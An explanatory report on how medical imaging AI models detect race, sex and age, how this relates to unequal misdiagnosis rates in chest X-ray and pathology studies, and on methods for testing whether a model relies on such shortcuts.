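Hospitals may also X-ray different groups of patients in different ways. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical settings affect how networks recognise race, and that correcting for them reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency to miss disease more often in some groups. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite this work as evidence that the view (the direction in which the beam crosses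 the chest) contributes strongly to race recognition, so they left side views out of their own data.

Lotter's second finding suggests that a model can make more errors for one racial group without detecting race. For example, if a disease model scores bedside X-rays too low, and Black patients have them more often than white patients, the model will miss more disease in Black patients. Correcting its scores for bedside images will narrow the gap.

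Settings cannot be the whole explanation. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) used images from a single model of mobile X-ray machine, fixed the tube voltage, which determines how penetrating the beam is, and limited the exposure to a narrow range. A network still separated Black from white patients with an AUROC of 0.99, the same as without these controls. The exposure could still vary fourfold, and individual machines may have been configured differently, but neither seems likely to account for a score that high. Settings can still influence a network's prediction even if the network could identify race without them.

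Burns and colleagues also tested how much information remains without any shapes. They replaced each X-ray with a list of the percentage of its pixels at each grey level, and a model trained on these lists reached an AUROC of up to 0.77. Grey levels depend on both body build and the machine, so this result doesn't show which of them the model relied on.

When images from several hospitals are pooled, the hospital becomes another cue to race. Of the patients with a known race in Gichoya and colleagues' data, 51% at Emory were Black, compared with 7% at Stanford. Ranking the pooled patients by hospital alone would identify Black patients with an AUROC of 0.72. Networks trained on The Cancer Genome Atlas could infer ancestry from a hospital's staining in the same way. Pooling does not explain the chest X-ray results, because Gichoya and colleagues trained on each collection separately. Performance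 also held up when they used images from a single hospital location or a single type of equipment.

### Race by way of other traits

A network can appear to recognise race when it is detecting other patient characteristics. In heart ultrasound, Duffy and colleagues' network predicted race much less well than sex, with AUROCs for race of 0.63 to 0.71 at the outside hospital. They suspected that even this result came from other differences between the racial groups, and tested this by changing which patients were in the training data.

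In one version of the experiment, 80% of the white patients were men and 80% of the other patients were women. The network predicted race better as the groups became more unequal. Across the experiments with sex and age, the AUROC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. It was at the upper end of that range when all the white patients were men and all the others were women, or when the groups differed completely in age. The network then predicted race about as well as it predicted sex or age, but it would be useless for predicting race in a balanced group of patients. Changing the racial mix hardly affected how well networks predicted sex or age.

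Differences in illness could have a similar effect. A list of each patient's other diagnoses, without any image, separated white patients from the rest with an AUROC of 0.62. Duffy and colleagues conclude that most of the race prediction from ultrasound could come from such traits. This explanation fits chest X-rays less well, because age, sex, disease and body build together predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.65, while the images reached 0.97 or more. For the explanation to hold, the X-rays would have to show traits that the medical record leaves out.

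### Foundation models and tissue slides

Foundation models learn demographic information without demographic labels. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) recovered sex from three encoders' chest X-ray features with an AUROC of 0.99, although two of the encoders had trained only on everyday photographs. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on the features of five encoders identified sex with a balanced accuracy of 0.68 to 0.95.

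A simple probe can fail to detect race in a model's encoding of an image even when the information is there. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested encoders trained on images paired with text. A nearest-neighbour classifier was close to chance for race with almost all of them, and a linear probe failed with some, but a small neural network could still predict race.

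Chen and colleagues carried out the largest survey, with 1.3 million tissue slides from 257,322 patients at Mount Sinai. They used a pathology foundation model's features to predict sex, age group and race separately in up to 25 organs. The average AUROC was 0.828 for sex, 0.733 for age and 0.662 for race, but results varied widely between organs. Race was easiest to predict from skin (0.793), possibly because of pigment, while predictions from the pancreas were close to chance (0.526). The AUROC for sex reached 0.970 in stomach tissue. Possible reasons include different types of stomach cancer and different reactions to infection, but the study did not test them.

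Differences in diagnosis explained little of this, because the average AUROC for race fell by only about 0.01 when the researchers compared patients with similar diagnoses. Mount Sinai stains and scans its slides centrally, so a hospital signature is less likely there than in The Cancer Genome Atlas. Doctors may still take biopsies for different reasons in different groups, and the text of a diagnosis would not always record those reasons.

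### Recognising race is different from using it

Radiologists cannot reliably identify race from a medical image, as these networks can. Trafton's MIT News article *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* quotes the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that they "cannot detect self-reported race from a chest X-ray". This claim rests more on professional experience than on measurement. Gichoya and colleagues describe it as a widely held but tacit belief, and radiologists have never trained for the task on thousands of labelled examples, as the networks did. In practice, a doctor who checks an AI diagnosis against the image will probably not notice if race influenced it.

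But the networks that scored 0.97 were trained to predict race, and a network trained to find disease may keep much less of that information. Sutariya and Petersen trained a disease model on the same Boston collection, and a probe on its features predicted race with an AUROC of 0.64. The comparison is inexact because they included Hispanic patients and had already removed some known cues. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the racial information in an X-ray does not reach a disease model's features in an easily usable form.

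Even when demographic information reaches a diagnostic model, it may not affect the diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that AI models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes", but their experiments measured how well networks recognise race, not whether a diagnosis relies on it. They took the evidence that diagnostic models make more errors in some groups from earlier studies.

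## Which patients are misdiagnosed more often, and is the shortcut to blame?

In several large studies, chest X-ray models missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and models for cancer slides were less accurate for Black patients than for white patients. Researchers have traced few of these gaps to a shortcut. Some gaps shrink or disappear when the groups being compared are similar in age and mix of disease. For others, several explanations fit the data about equally well.

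### Missed disease on chest X-rays

The best-known evidence comes from Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained a DenseNet-121 on each of three public collections (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the NIH's) and on all three together, a total of 707,626 images. One of the labels was "no finding", which an image gets if its report is not positive for any of the listed diseases. They defined underdiagnosis as the share of patients with a disease label whom the network classified as "no finding". This error matters most in triage, where software decides who sees a doctor first, because a patient wrongly classified as healthy has to wait.

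On MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups at once. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

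Women and younger patients also had the highest rates on CheXpert and on the combined data, but on the NIH collection the highest rates were among men and patients over 80. That exception is hard to interpret because the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses its researchers are studying, and the test set had just 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80. The racial results cover only MIMIC-CXR patients who had been admitted to intensive care, because the team had no race or insurance data for anyone else.

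Groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the networks selectively classified these groups as healthy, since a network that was merely less accurate for a group would make more errors of both kinds. This rules out random error, but the same pattern would appear if a single threshold for all groups suited some better than others, because lowering the threshold for "no finding" also produces more missed disease and fewer false alarms.

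### One threshold for groups with different disease rates

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that a single threshold should be expected to give unequal error rates when groups differ this much in how often they have the "no finding" label. In CheXpert, 7% of white women and 9% of Black women over 40 had that label, compared with 15% and 21% of those under 40.

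Suppose an X-ray has an ambiguous appearance that is four times as common in patients with no finding as in patients with disease. For a white woman over 40, it raises the odds of "no finding" from 7:93 to 28:93, a probability of 23%. For a Black woman under 40, it raises them from 21:79 to 84:79, a probability of 52%. Both probabilities are correct, but if both women are ill, a network with a 50% threshold will flag the older woman and wrongly classify the younger one as healthy.

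The network can do this only if it responds to age or race, or to something associated with them. Prevalence alone can't change the underdiagnosis rate, because that rate counts only people who are ill. So in this example, the prevalence explanation requires reliance on a patient attribute. Whether that reliance is a shortcut depends on why the groups differ, as with age and Alzheimer's disease. Ill patients in the two groups may also look different, for instance because younger people have milder disease.

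Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also measured what share of the patients classified as healthy were ill. This error rate was lower for women than for men and lower for younger patients than for older ones, the reverse of the underdiagnosis result. They attributed the reversal to differences in disease prevalence and pointed out that no imperfect classifier can equalise all of these error rates when prevalence differs between groups. They still considered equal underdiagnosis rates desirable, because belonging to a mostly healthy group doesn't help a patient who is ill.

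Biased labels are a harder problem. Suppose 100 women and 100 men have pneumonia, and doctors missed it in 20 of the women. Scored against the doctors' labels, a network that finds all 200 cases appears to raise 20 false alarms among women, while one that repeats the doctors' mistakes gets a perfect score. Bernhardt and colleagues argued that a test set with the same bias as the training data can therefore make a fair model look unfair, or the reverse. They thought correcting the labels was the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one. Random labelling errors add to the uncertainty. When Stanford's researchers compared CheXpert's automatic labels with radiologists' annotations, the "no finding" label had an F1 score of only 0.76, a measure that reflects both missed and false labels.

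However, the pneumonia example doesn't match the published result. A fair model tested on such labels would appear to raise more false alarms in the neglected group, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found fewer. Networks that had partly learned the doctors' habit would produce this pattern, and so would the prevalence effect.

*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), a second published comment, also questioned the original analysis. The original team's reply accepted several points, including the shift in prevalence, the difficulty of training on biased data and the problems with automatic labels, according to *Diagnosis*, a news item in The Pathologist (Lee, 2022). The team maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before hospitals use such models. The measured error rates are still unequal, but they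 do not prove that the networks learned to neglect particular groups.

### What remains when the patients are matched

Glocker and colleagues tested the critics' explanation on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They trained the same type of network and drew new test sets from the existing images, using some more than once, so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence. They compared the errors before and after matching.

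| Collection and patients | Ill but classified "no finding", original | Same, matched | Pleural effusion missed, original | Same, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, white | 20% | 20% | 23% | 22% |
| CheXpert, Black | 23% | 20% | 29% | 28% |
| MIMIC-CXR, white | 19% | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| MIMIC-CXR, Black | 25% | 21% | 21% | 20% |

For "no finding", matching removed the racial gap on CheXpert and cut it from six points to one on MIMIC-CXR. Changing the number of ill patients could not have done this alone, because the rate is calculated only among ill patients. Matching probably reduced the gap by making the groups more similar in age and mix of diseases. Black patients in CheXpert were on average five to eight years younger than the other groups, and the network tended to place younger patients nearer "no finding". Age may therefore explain much of the apparent racial gap.

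The gap in missed effusions did not close. Black patients also had fewer false alarms for effusion, so the network was giving them lower scores overall. On MIMIC-CXR, after matching, it was still slightly better at telling which patients had effusions among Black patients than among white patients (AUROC 0.90 against 0.89), so the problem there is where the threshold falls. On CheXpert, it was also somewhat worse at telling this among Black patients (0.85 against 0.87).

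A racial shortcut could produce this error. In both collections, effusion was less common in images of Black patients than in images of white patients (33% against 41% in CheXpert, and 16% against 27% in MIMIC-CXR). A network that had learned this association would give Black patients lower effusion scores, even in a test set where the association no longer held.

In one of several tests for such reliance, Glocker and colleagues ran each network on the other collection, and the gaps stayed about the same. They took this as a sign that the make-up of the test sets caused the gaps. But Black patients had fewer effusions in both collections, so both networks could have learned the same shortcut.

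They also examined the directions in which the network's features varied most. The first separated disease from "no finding", and race and sex showed no obvious pattern along any of the first four, although a statistical test found that effusion scores were distributed differently for Black patients. A probe could predict race from the features with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.80, but it did about as well on a network trained only on everyday photographs, so training on disease had apparently not made race easier to recover.

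Finally, they trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. It detected disease about as well as the original network, so information about race did not seem to help. But on the original MIMIC-CXR test set, it missed 26% of effusions in Black patients and 14% in white patients, so the gap grew from 5 points to 12. On the original CheXpert test set, the gap grew from 6 points to 8. The gap was larger in the networks that encoded race more strongly, as expected if race were a shortcut, but the comparison used single networks, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the original networks used race, but did not rule it out.

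### A vision-language model and three radiologists

Biased disease labels might have less effect on a model trained without them. CheXzero, a vision-language model, learned by matching MIMIC-CXR images with the text of their reports. It makes a diagnosis by comparing an image with sentences such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia".

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero on five X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. On MIMIC-CXR, the model underdiagnosed women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 more often than others, and Black women even more often. Underdiagnosis rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points.

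In the Spanish collection, the researchers examined 48 findings that CheXzero could detect reasonably well. For 31 of them, the share of missed cases differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women. For 45, it differed by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. For breathing tubes in the neck, the model missed every case in one of these age groups and none in the other. Only 163 images across all ages showed such a tube, so the smaller group may have contained very few.

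Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with three board-certified radiologists on the two datasets with suitable annotations, CheXpert's test set and the Vietnamese data. On CheXpert, the model's accuracy was similar to or better than the radiologists' for three conditions, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94. However, its rate of missed disease varied more than theirs by sex, age and race, and the gap between white men and Black women was also larger.

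The racial comparison rests on few patients, because the Vietnamese data do not record race and CheXpert's test set has only 666 images. If the test set has the same racial mix as the full collection, about 36 of its images show Black patients. Perhaps half of those show women, and not all of these women would have the condition in question. The reported p-values, one of them below 10⁻²⁰⁰, can't reflect the uncertainty that comes with so small a sample. They probably come from comparing 1,000 resampled versions of the same images. The finding that the model has larger gaps than radiologists is therefore much less certain for Black women than for women in general.

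Training without labels also had no consistent effect on fairness. Compared with a conventional network of similar accuracy, CheXzero, which was trained this way, had smaller fairness gaps on MIMIC-CXR but generally larger ones on the other datasets.

Yang and colleagues suggest that encoded demographics might drive the gaps. A probe identified Black patients from CheXzero's features with an AUROC of 0.78, whereas the radiologists judging race from the same 480 X-rays did only marginally better than guessing. Trafton reports that an earlier MIT study also found larger gaps in models that encoded demographics more strongly. Neither result shows that the diagnosis depends on race. A more direct test would be to erase race from the features and check whether the diagnosis changes.

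Yang and colleagues added the patient's demographic group to the sentences, as in "The female patient has pneumonia". This narrowed the gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia.

### Cancer slides

Anurag Vaidya, Richard Chen and colleagues (2024) found that AI models for analysing cancer slides were more accurate for white patients than for Black patients (Mass General Brigham, *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models*). They trained the models on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) and a brain tumour collection, EBRAINS, both made up mostly of white patients, and tested them on slides from more than 4,300 patients. The gap was under 4% for telling breast cancer subtypes apart, 10.9% for lung cancer subtypes and 16% for predicting mutations in the IDH1 gene in brain tumours.

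Standard corrections, such as giving more weight to under-represented patients during training, barely reduced the gaps. Features from pathology foundation models reduced them more but did not close them. These richer features can also encode patient attributes, so it would be odd for them to help if the gaps came only from a racial shortcut. They seem more likely to have helped by improving recognition of the tumour itself.

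Caruso's *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples* describes a broader study, published by a Harvard-led team in December 2025. The researchers tested four pathology models on slides from 20 types of cancer and found performance gaps by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. The models had trouble distinguishing lung cancer subtypes in African American patients and in men, and breast cancer subtypes in younger patients. They also struggled to detect breast, kidney, thyroid and stomach cancers in some groups.

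The team proposed three causes for the gaps. Some groups supplied fewer slides, but gaps also appeared between groups with similar numbers. Some cancers are more common in certain groups, so the models may have learned to recognise them better there. The models may also have used the visible effects of certain mutations to identify a cancer type, which works less well in groups where those mutations are rarer. These mutations are genuine signs of the disease, so relying on them is not a shortcut in the usual sense, but it can fail for patients whose cancer lacks them.

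To reduce the gaps, the researchers developed FAIR-Path, which uses contrastive learning, a technique that trains a model to give some slides more similar features and others less similar ones. FAIR-Path emphasises differences between cancer types and plays down differences between demographic groups. Caruso reports that it reduced the disparities by around 88%. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, gives the figure as "up to 88.5%", which would make it the best result rather than a typical one.

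Kun-Hsing Yu, the senior author, said that the models infer demographics from the slides and rely on them for the diagnosis. FAIR-Path's success is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because the same training also teaches the network to separate cancer types more clearly. That could help most in the groups where the network had been doing worst.

### Other explanations for the gaps

Networks can misdiagnose a group more often because too few of its members are in the training data. *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers* (Larrazabal et al., 2020) found that chest X-ray networks did worse on whichever sex was badly under-represented in training. But imbalance can hardly explain why networks missed more disease in women on MIMIC-CXR, where 48% of the images showed women.

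Sample size doesn't explain the racial pattern in MIMIC-CXR. Asian patients supplied only 4% of the images used by Glocker and colleagues, yet the network wrongly classified 17% of the ill ones as "no finding", a lower rate than for white patients. Small samples are a more plausible cause of racial differences in pathology. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* grouped its TCGA lung cancer patients into 678 white patients, 98 from all other groups and 165 of unreported race.

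Late arrival at hospital, which is common among patients with poor access to care, doesn't seem to explain the chest X-ray results. Advanced disease is usually easier to see, so a network should miss less of it. The kind of disease may matter more than its stage. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the patients their networks missed were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have an effusion. A group with more of the diseases that are hard to see will have a higher underdiagnosis rate even if the network detects each disease equally well in every group.

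The same disease can also look different across groups. *How do deep-learning models generalize across populations?* cites evidence that African American patients have less severe emphysema on CT scans than white patients with equally impaired lungs. A network that learned what emphysema looks like in white patients could miss chronic lung disease in Black patients even if it did not detect race.

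Lotter reduced underdiagnosis bias in chest X-ray models by correcting for technical settings, so differences in how the images were taken explain part of at least one racial gap in underdiagnosis. Removing race from the network's features would be the wrong remedy for that part.

Gaps also appear in eye imaging, but they don't always disadvantage women. *Evaluate underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis bias of deep learning model* (2023) reports underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis biases affecting women and people under 60 in a glaucoma model. In *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology*, models were more accurate for women, who were the majority in those datasets. The gap was similar for every encoder tested, so it probably comes from the data or the patients rather than the design of a particular network.

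The clearest evidence that a demographic shortcut can produce a gap between patient groups comes from experiments in which researchers controlled the demographic attribute or its association with disease. Brown and colleagues exaggerated the link between age and effusion in their training data, and this produced a gap, but their result does not show how much of the gap in ordinary data has the same cause.

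*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same 286 radiology cases, presenting each case with eight combinations of race and sex and changing nothing else. With basic prompts, accuracy differed significantly between groups in ten comparisons, so the models must have relied on the stated race or sex. None of the differences was significant when the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. However, the researchers assigned race and sex to the cases, so the study does not show whether a model that infers race from an X-ray uses it in the same way.

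For networks trained on ordinary chest X-rays, the missed effusions in Black patients are still the best candidate for an error caused by a racial shortcut. Nobody has yet shown whether the cause is a shortcut, biased labels or differences in how the effusions look.

### Research models and harm to patients

These studies measured errors on stored images, and the output did not affect any patient's care. The OECD's AI incident monitor collects news coverage of the FAIR-Path study on a page titled *AI Pathology Models Exhibit Demographic Bias in Cancer Diagnosis* (2025). One entry describes the bias as a plausible risk of harm and notes that the article reports no injury.

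A research model's gap in misdiagnosis between patient groups could shrink or grow in a clinic. A radiologist who reads every image may catch what the software missed, but if the software is used for triage, its mistakes could delay that reading. The effect also depends on what the software replaces, since doctors underdiagnose some of the same groups. Measuring the effect would require following patients whose doctors used the model and similar patients whose doctors did not, then comparing their diagnoses and treatment. Caruso reports that Yu's team hopes to study how bias in AI contributes to differences in patient outcomes.

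## How can one tell whether a model relies on a shortcut?

Tests for shortcuts differ in how much they can prove. An audit of the training data shows which shortcuts a model could learn, and a probe shows which attributes it encodes. To show that the model relies on an attribute, researchers need an experiment that varies it, by selecting different test patients, editing the image or altering the model's features. Even then, the model's use of the attribute may be justified, or the model may only appear to use it because the attribute and the disease change the image in similar ways. A test from November 2026 is designed to distinguish shortcuts from this kind of overlap.

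### Auditing the data before training

In August 2026, news outlets reported on G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that checks a dataset for possible shortcuts. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of skin photographs from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The clinics use different cameras, and the cancer clinic's photographs often include a ruler for tracking a tumour's growth, so a network could learn to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer.

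The paper behind the news is by Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*. Their tool gives each recorded attribute two scores. Utility is how much the attribute A reveals about the label Y, measured by their mutual information:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty left once the attribute is known. The researchers adjust the result for the number of categories, so an attribute that fully determines the diagnosis scores 1.

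Detectability is how well a network can infer the attribute from the image. The researchers train a network to predict the attribute, test it on images not used in training, and compute the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. When the disease affects the image, they train separate networks on diseased and healthy patients, because a single network might predict a patient's age just by recognising a disease of old age.

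An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high. The researchers applied the tool to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions labelled malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
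| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image height, image width and year are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. The researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions, so the networks must have inferred the original height from other traces in the picture.

Even a utility as small as 0.05 can matter. In the two-hospital example from the first section, knowing the hospital removes only 0.11 of the 0.65 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis, yet ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.745. To relate utility to AUROC, Drenkow and colleagues planted an artificial mark in the skin images, trained networks on them, and tested the networks on images where the mark pointed to the wrong diagnosis. When the mark's utility matched that of the real attributes, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly a worst case, because the mark was perfectly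 visible and its link to the disease was completely reversed in the test.

An earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), compared its scores with the behaviour of hundreds of trained models and reliably identified artefacts that caused bias, including some that were nearly imperceptible. But an audit can only show what a model might learn. A real risk factor visible in the image also scores high on both measures, so someone who knows the disease has to interpret the list.

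The audit also covers only recorded attributes and scores them one at a time. In Camelyon17-WILDS, each hospital supplied equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so the hospital attribute would have a utility of zero, but networks trained on that data still fail at new hospitals.

### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe can show whether a trained model encodes an attribute, but this reveals little about whether the model relies on it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) show this in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*. They trained networks to detect pleural effusion on two sets of 10,000 CheXpert images. In the biased set, 4,975 of the 5,000 images with effusion came from women, and 4,975 of the 5,000 without it came from men. In the balanced set, half the images in each class came from women.

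A probe recovered sex almost as well from the balanced network (AUROC 0.909) as from the biased one (0.924), but the two networks behaved very differently on a balanced test set. Of the four combinations of sex and diagnosis, the biased network was right about 26% of the time on the one it handled worst. The balanced network did much better on its own worst group.

Sharma found a case in which the model that encoded more demographic information depended on it less. On PAPILA, a collection of eye photographs, a probe explained 65% of the variation in patients' ages from the features of RETFound, a retinal foundation model, and 34% from those of DINOv2, a general-purpose model. But when Sharma removed age and sex from the features, a glaucoma classifier built on DINOv2 lost more accuracy than one built on RETFound.

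Running many detectors at once does not solve this problem. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 detection methods that work on a model's features. On artificial data with no shortcut, three of them flagged one every time. Requiring at least seven of the 12 methods that could run on the artificial data to flag a shortcut removed these false alarms, but would also have missed a weak planted signal that only five methods flagged. In CheXpert features, between six and eight of the 13 methods flagged sex, or three to five of 10 when the three unreliable methods were excluded. The researchers count a shortcut as present when features still depend on an attribute among patients with the same diagnosis. This report calls that encoding, so even if every method flagged sex, that would not show that the model relies on sex to make a diagnosis.

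### Saliency maps and OSCAR

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, can suggest a shortcut if it highlights a side marker or a chest drain, but it may depend more on the image than on the model. *RoentMod* (2025) cites studies in which maps stayed nearly identical after researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers, although a map that reflects what the network learned should change. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) includes this check in its method, randomising the last layers and comparing the maps before and after.

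Sex leaves no single mark on an X-ray that a person could spot on a map, so Achara and colleagues developed OSCAR, which compares maps across a whole dataset without relying on visual inspection. It needs three networks: the disease model under test, a second disease model trained on data balanced by sex, and a network trained to predict sex. For each network, OSCAR divides every map into regions, ranks them by importance, and uses each region's median rank over all the test images to produce a single ranking.

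Two networks may rank regions alike because both focus on the lungs. OSCAR therefore removes the part of the other two rankings that the balanced model's ranking predicts, then correlates what is left. A high correlation means the tested model gives more weight than the balanced one to the regions that reveal sex.

For the biased effusion networks, this partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the type of network and how the researchers divided the image. It fell towards zero as they added women without effusion and men with effusion to the training data. The probe's score barely changed in one of the two types of network, so OSCAR tracked reliance much better. For Alzheimer's disease and sex on brain scans, the correlation was 0.89.

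A correlation between maps is still indirect evidence, because two networks can use the same region for different reasons. In chest X-rays, for example, breast tissue casts a shadow over the lower lungs, where fluid also collects. Achara and colleagues tested whether the regions mattered by weakening the features there during prediction. In photographs of faces, where networks had used gender to predict hair colour, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 21% to 75% for one type of network. In the chest X-rays, it rose from 26% to 30% for one type and fell from 35% to 33% for the other. The sex signal was probably too spread out for a map to isolate.

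Attribution works better when a shortcut is in one place. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) planted a hospital token in chest X-rays for a classifier that used both images and text. Its method changes each input to measure how much that input contributes. The region it identified overlapped with the token by 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.15 for the best other method tested.

OSCAR also requires aligned images, and its medians can hide a shortcut that affects only a few patients. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) addresses the second problem by grouping maps with similar patterns. It is meant for cases where the cue is not known in advance and may differ between images.

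### Test sets that break the link

A more direct test of reliance uses patients for whom the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. An ordinary random split does not select for such patients. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, test images often contain the same misleading correlations as the training images.

*DDxBasis* (2026) compares two AUROCs. The first uses diseased patients from the group where the disease is common and healthy patients from the group where it is rare, so a shortcut raises the score. The second swaps the groups, so the shortcut lowers it. The difference between the two scores measures how much the model's ranking of patients depends on their group.

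In the two-hospital example, the model that uses both a real finding and the hospital ranks 96% of pairs correctly when the diseased patient comes from hospital A, where disease is common, and the healthy one from B. It ranks only 64% correctly when the hospitals are swapped, a gap of 32 percentage points. A model that used only the finding would rank 80% correctly both ways. Both models have an AUROC of 0.80 within each hospital, so computing it there would not distinguish them. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) similarly shows that adding a constant to the score of every patient of one sex leaves the AUROC within each sex unchanged.

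*DDxBasis* reported a gap of 0.225 for beam direction in a chest X-ray classifier. The gaps for three other suspected cues were 0.046 or less, below the preset threshold of 0.05.

This method can mislead if the disease itself looks different in the two groups. Patients X-rayed in bed are usually sicker, so their effusions may be larger and easier to see. The same objection applies to chest drains and collapsed lungs, unless the score falls below 0.5, as it did in the study described earlier.

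Patients who break the link between drain and collapsed lung are also scarce. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) tests for the drain shortcut on 100 patients, with 25 for each combination of drain and collapsed lung. If a model is right for 20 of the 25 patients in one group, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy for that group is about 16 percentage points.

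Preserved-site cross-validation breaks the link between hospital and diagnosis in a similar way, although unfamiliar staining can also lower its scores.

### Editing the image

When a test compares different patients, other differences between them could always explain the result. Phuntsho and colleagues recommend changing the suspected cue while keeping the clinical content the same, then checking whether the prediction changes. DeGrave and colleagues did this by pasting side markers from one X-ray onto another.

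Editing an image can also rule out a suspected shortcut. In *DDxBasis*, the gap of 0.046 was associated with film rotation, which leaves black corners in the image. The researchers filled the corners with the grey of the film's border, reducing the black area from 4.6% to 0.2% of the image. The gap stayed about the same, at 0.051. The classifier was therefore not using the corners, and something else about those films must explain the gap.

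Researchers can't directly edit the patient's sex or the scanner type in an X-ray, so they use image-generating networks to change them. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) trains one on PadChest, a Spanish collection of more than 160,000 X-rays. The generator infers hidden values that, together with the patient's sex and the scanner type, reproduce the original image. It then switches the sex or scanner type and generates the image again with the same hidden values, which is meant to preserve the patient's anatomy.

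The result depends on the generator learning only what the scanner changes. The researchers assume that scanner and sex each influence the image and are otherwise unrelated, and they do not give the generator the diagnosis. If one scanner was used mostly for sicker patients, the generator could learn to draw sicker lungs whenever it switches an image to that scanner. If a diagnostic model then raised its score, it would be responding correctly to the lungs, but the test would wrongly report a scanner shortcut.

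*Counterfactual Marginalisation* guards against some of this by treating effusion, race and lung size as factors that shape the image. It generates 16 versions of each patient's image, covering both sexes at eight ages from 20 to 90. If a model's effusion score varies across the 16, the model relies on sex or age, though that reliance may not be a shortcut.

### Changing how strongly the model encodes an attribute

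Brown and colleagues change the model instead of the image. Their method, shortcut testing (ShorT), checks whether unequal error rates depend on how much the model encodes an attribute such as age. They give the disease network a second output, which predicts age from the same backbone. During training, they multiply this output's influence on the backbone by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the backbone retain more information about age, a negative one makes it discard some, and zero gives an ordinary disease model.

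For effusion, they trained 125 networks on the NIH collection, using five random seeds for each of 25 factors. They then measured how accurately a probe could predict age from each network's features. The probe's average error ranged from close to 6.4 years, which a dedicated age network achieved, to about 13.6 years, the error from always guessing the average age. They measured unfairness as how much the true and false positive rates changed with age. If an age shortcut causes the gap, networks that encode more age should be less fair.

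| Diagnosis | Attribute | Average age difference between patients with and without the condition | Correlation between encoding and unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | age | 3.1 years | 0.22 (p = 0.016) |
| Effusion, difference exaggerated | age | 11.2 years | 0.67 (p < 0.001) |
| Effusion, ages balanced | age | approximately none | −0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Enlarged heart | race | not applicable | 0.47 (p < 0.001) |
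| Acne | age | 18.6 years | 0.18 (p = 0.07) |

In the three effusion results, the correlation grows with the age difference and disappears without it, as it should if the test works. The enlarged-heart networks, trained on CheXpert for a comparison of Black and white patients, are evidence of a racial shortcut in data that nobody had manipulated. Some of these networks were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate, so accurate diagnosis did not require the gap between the two groups.

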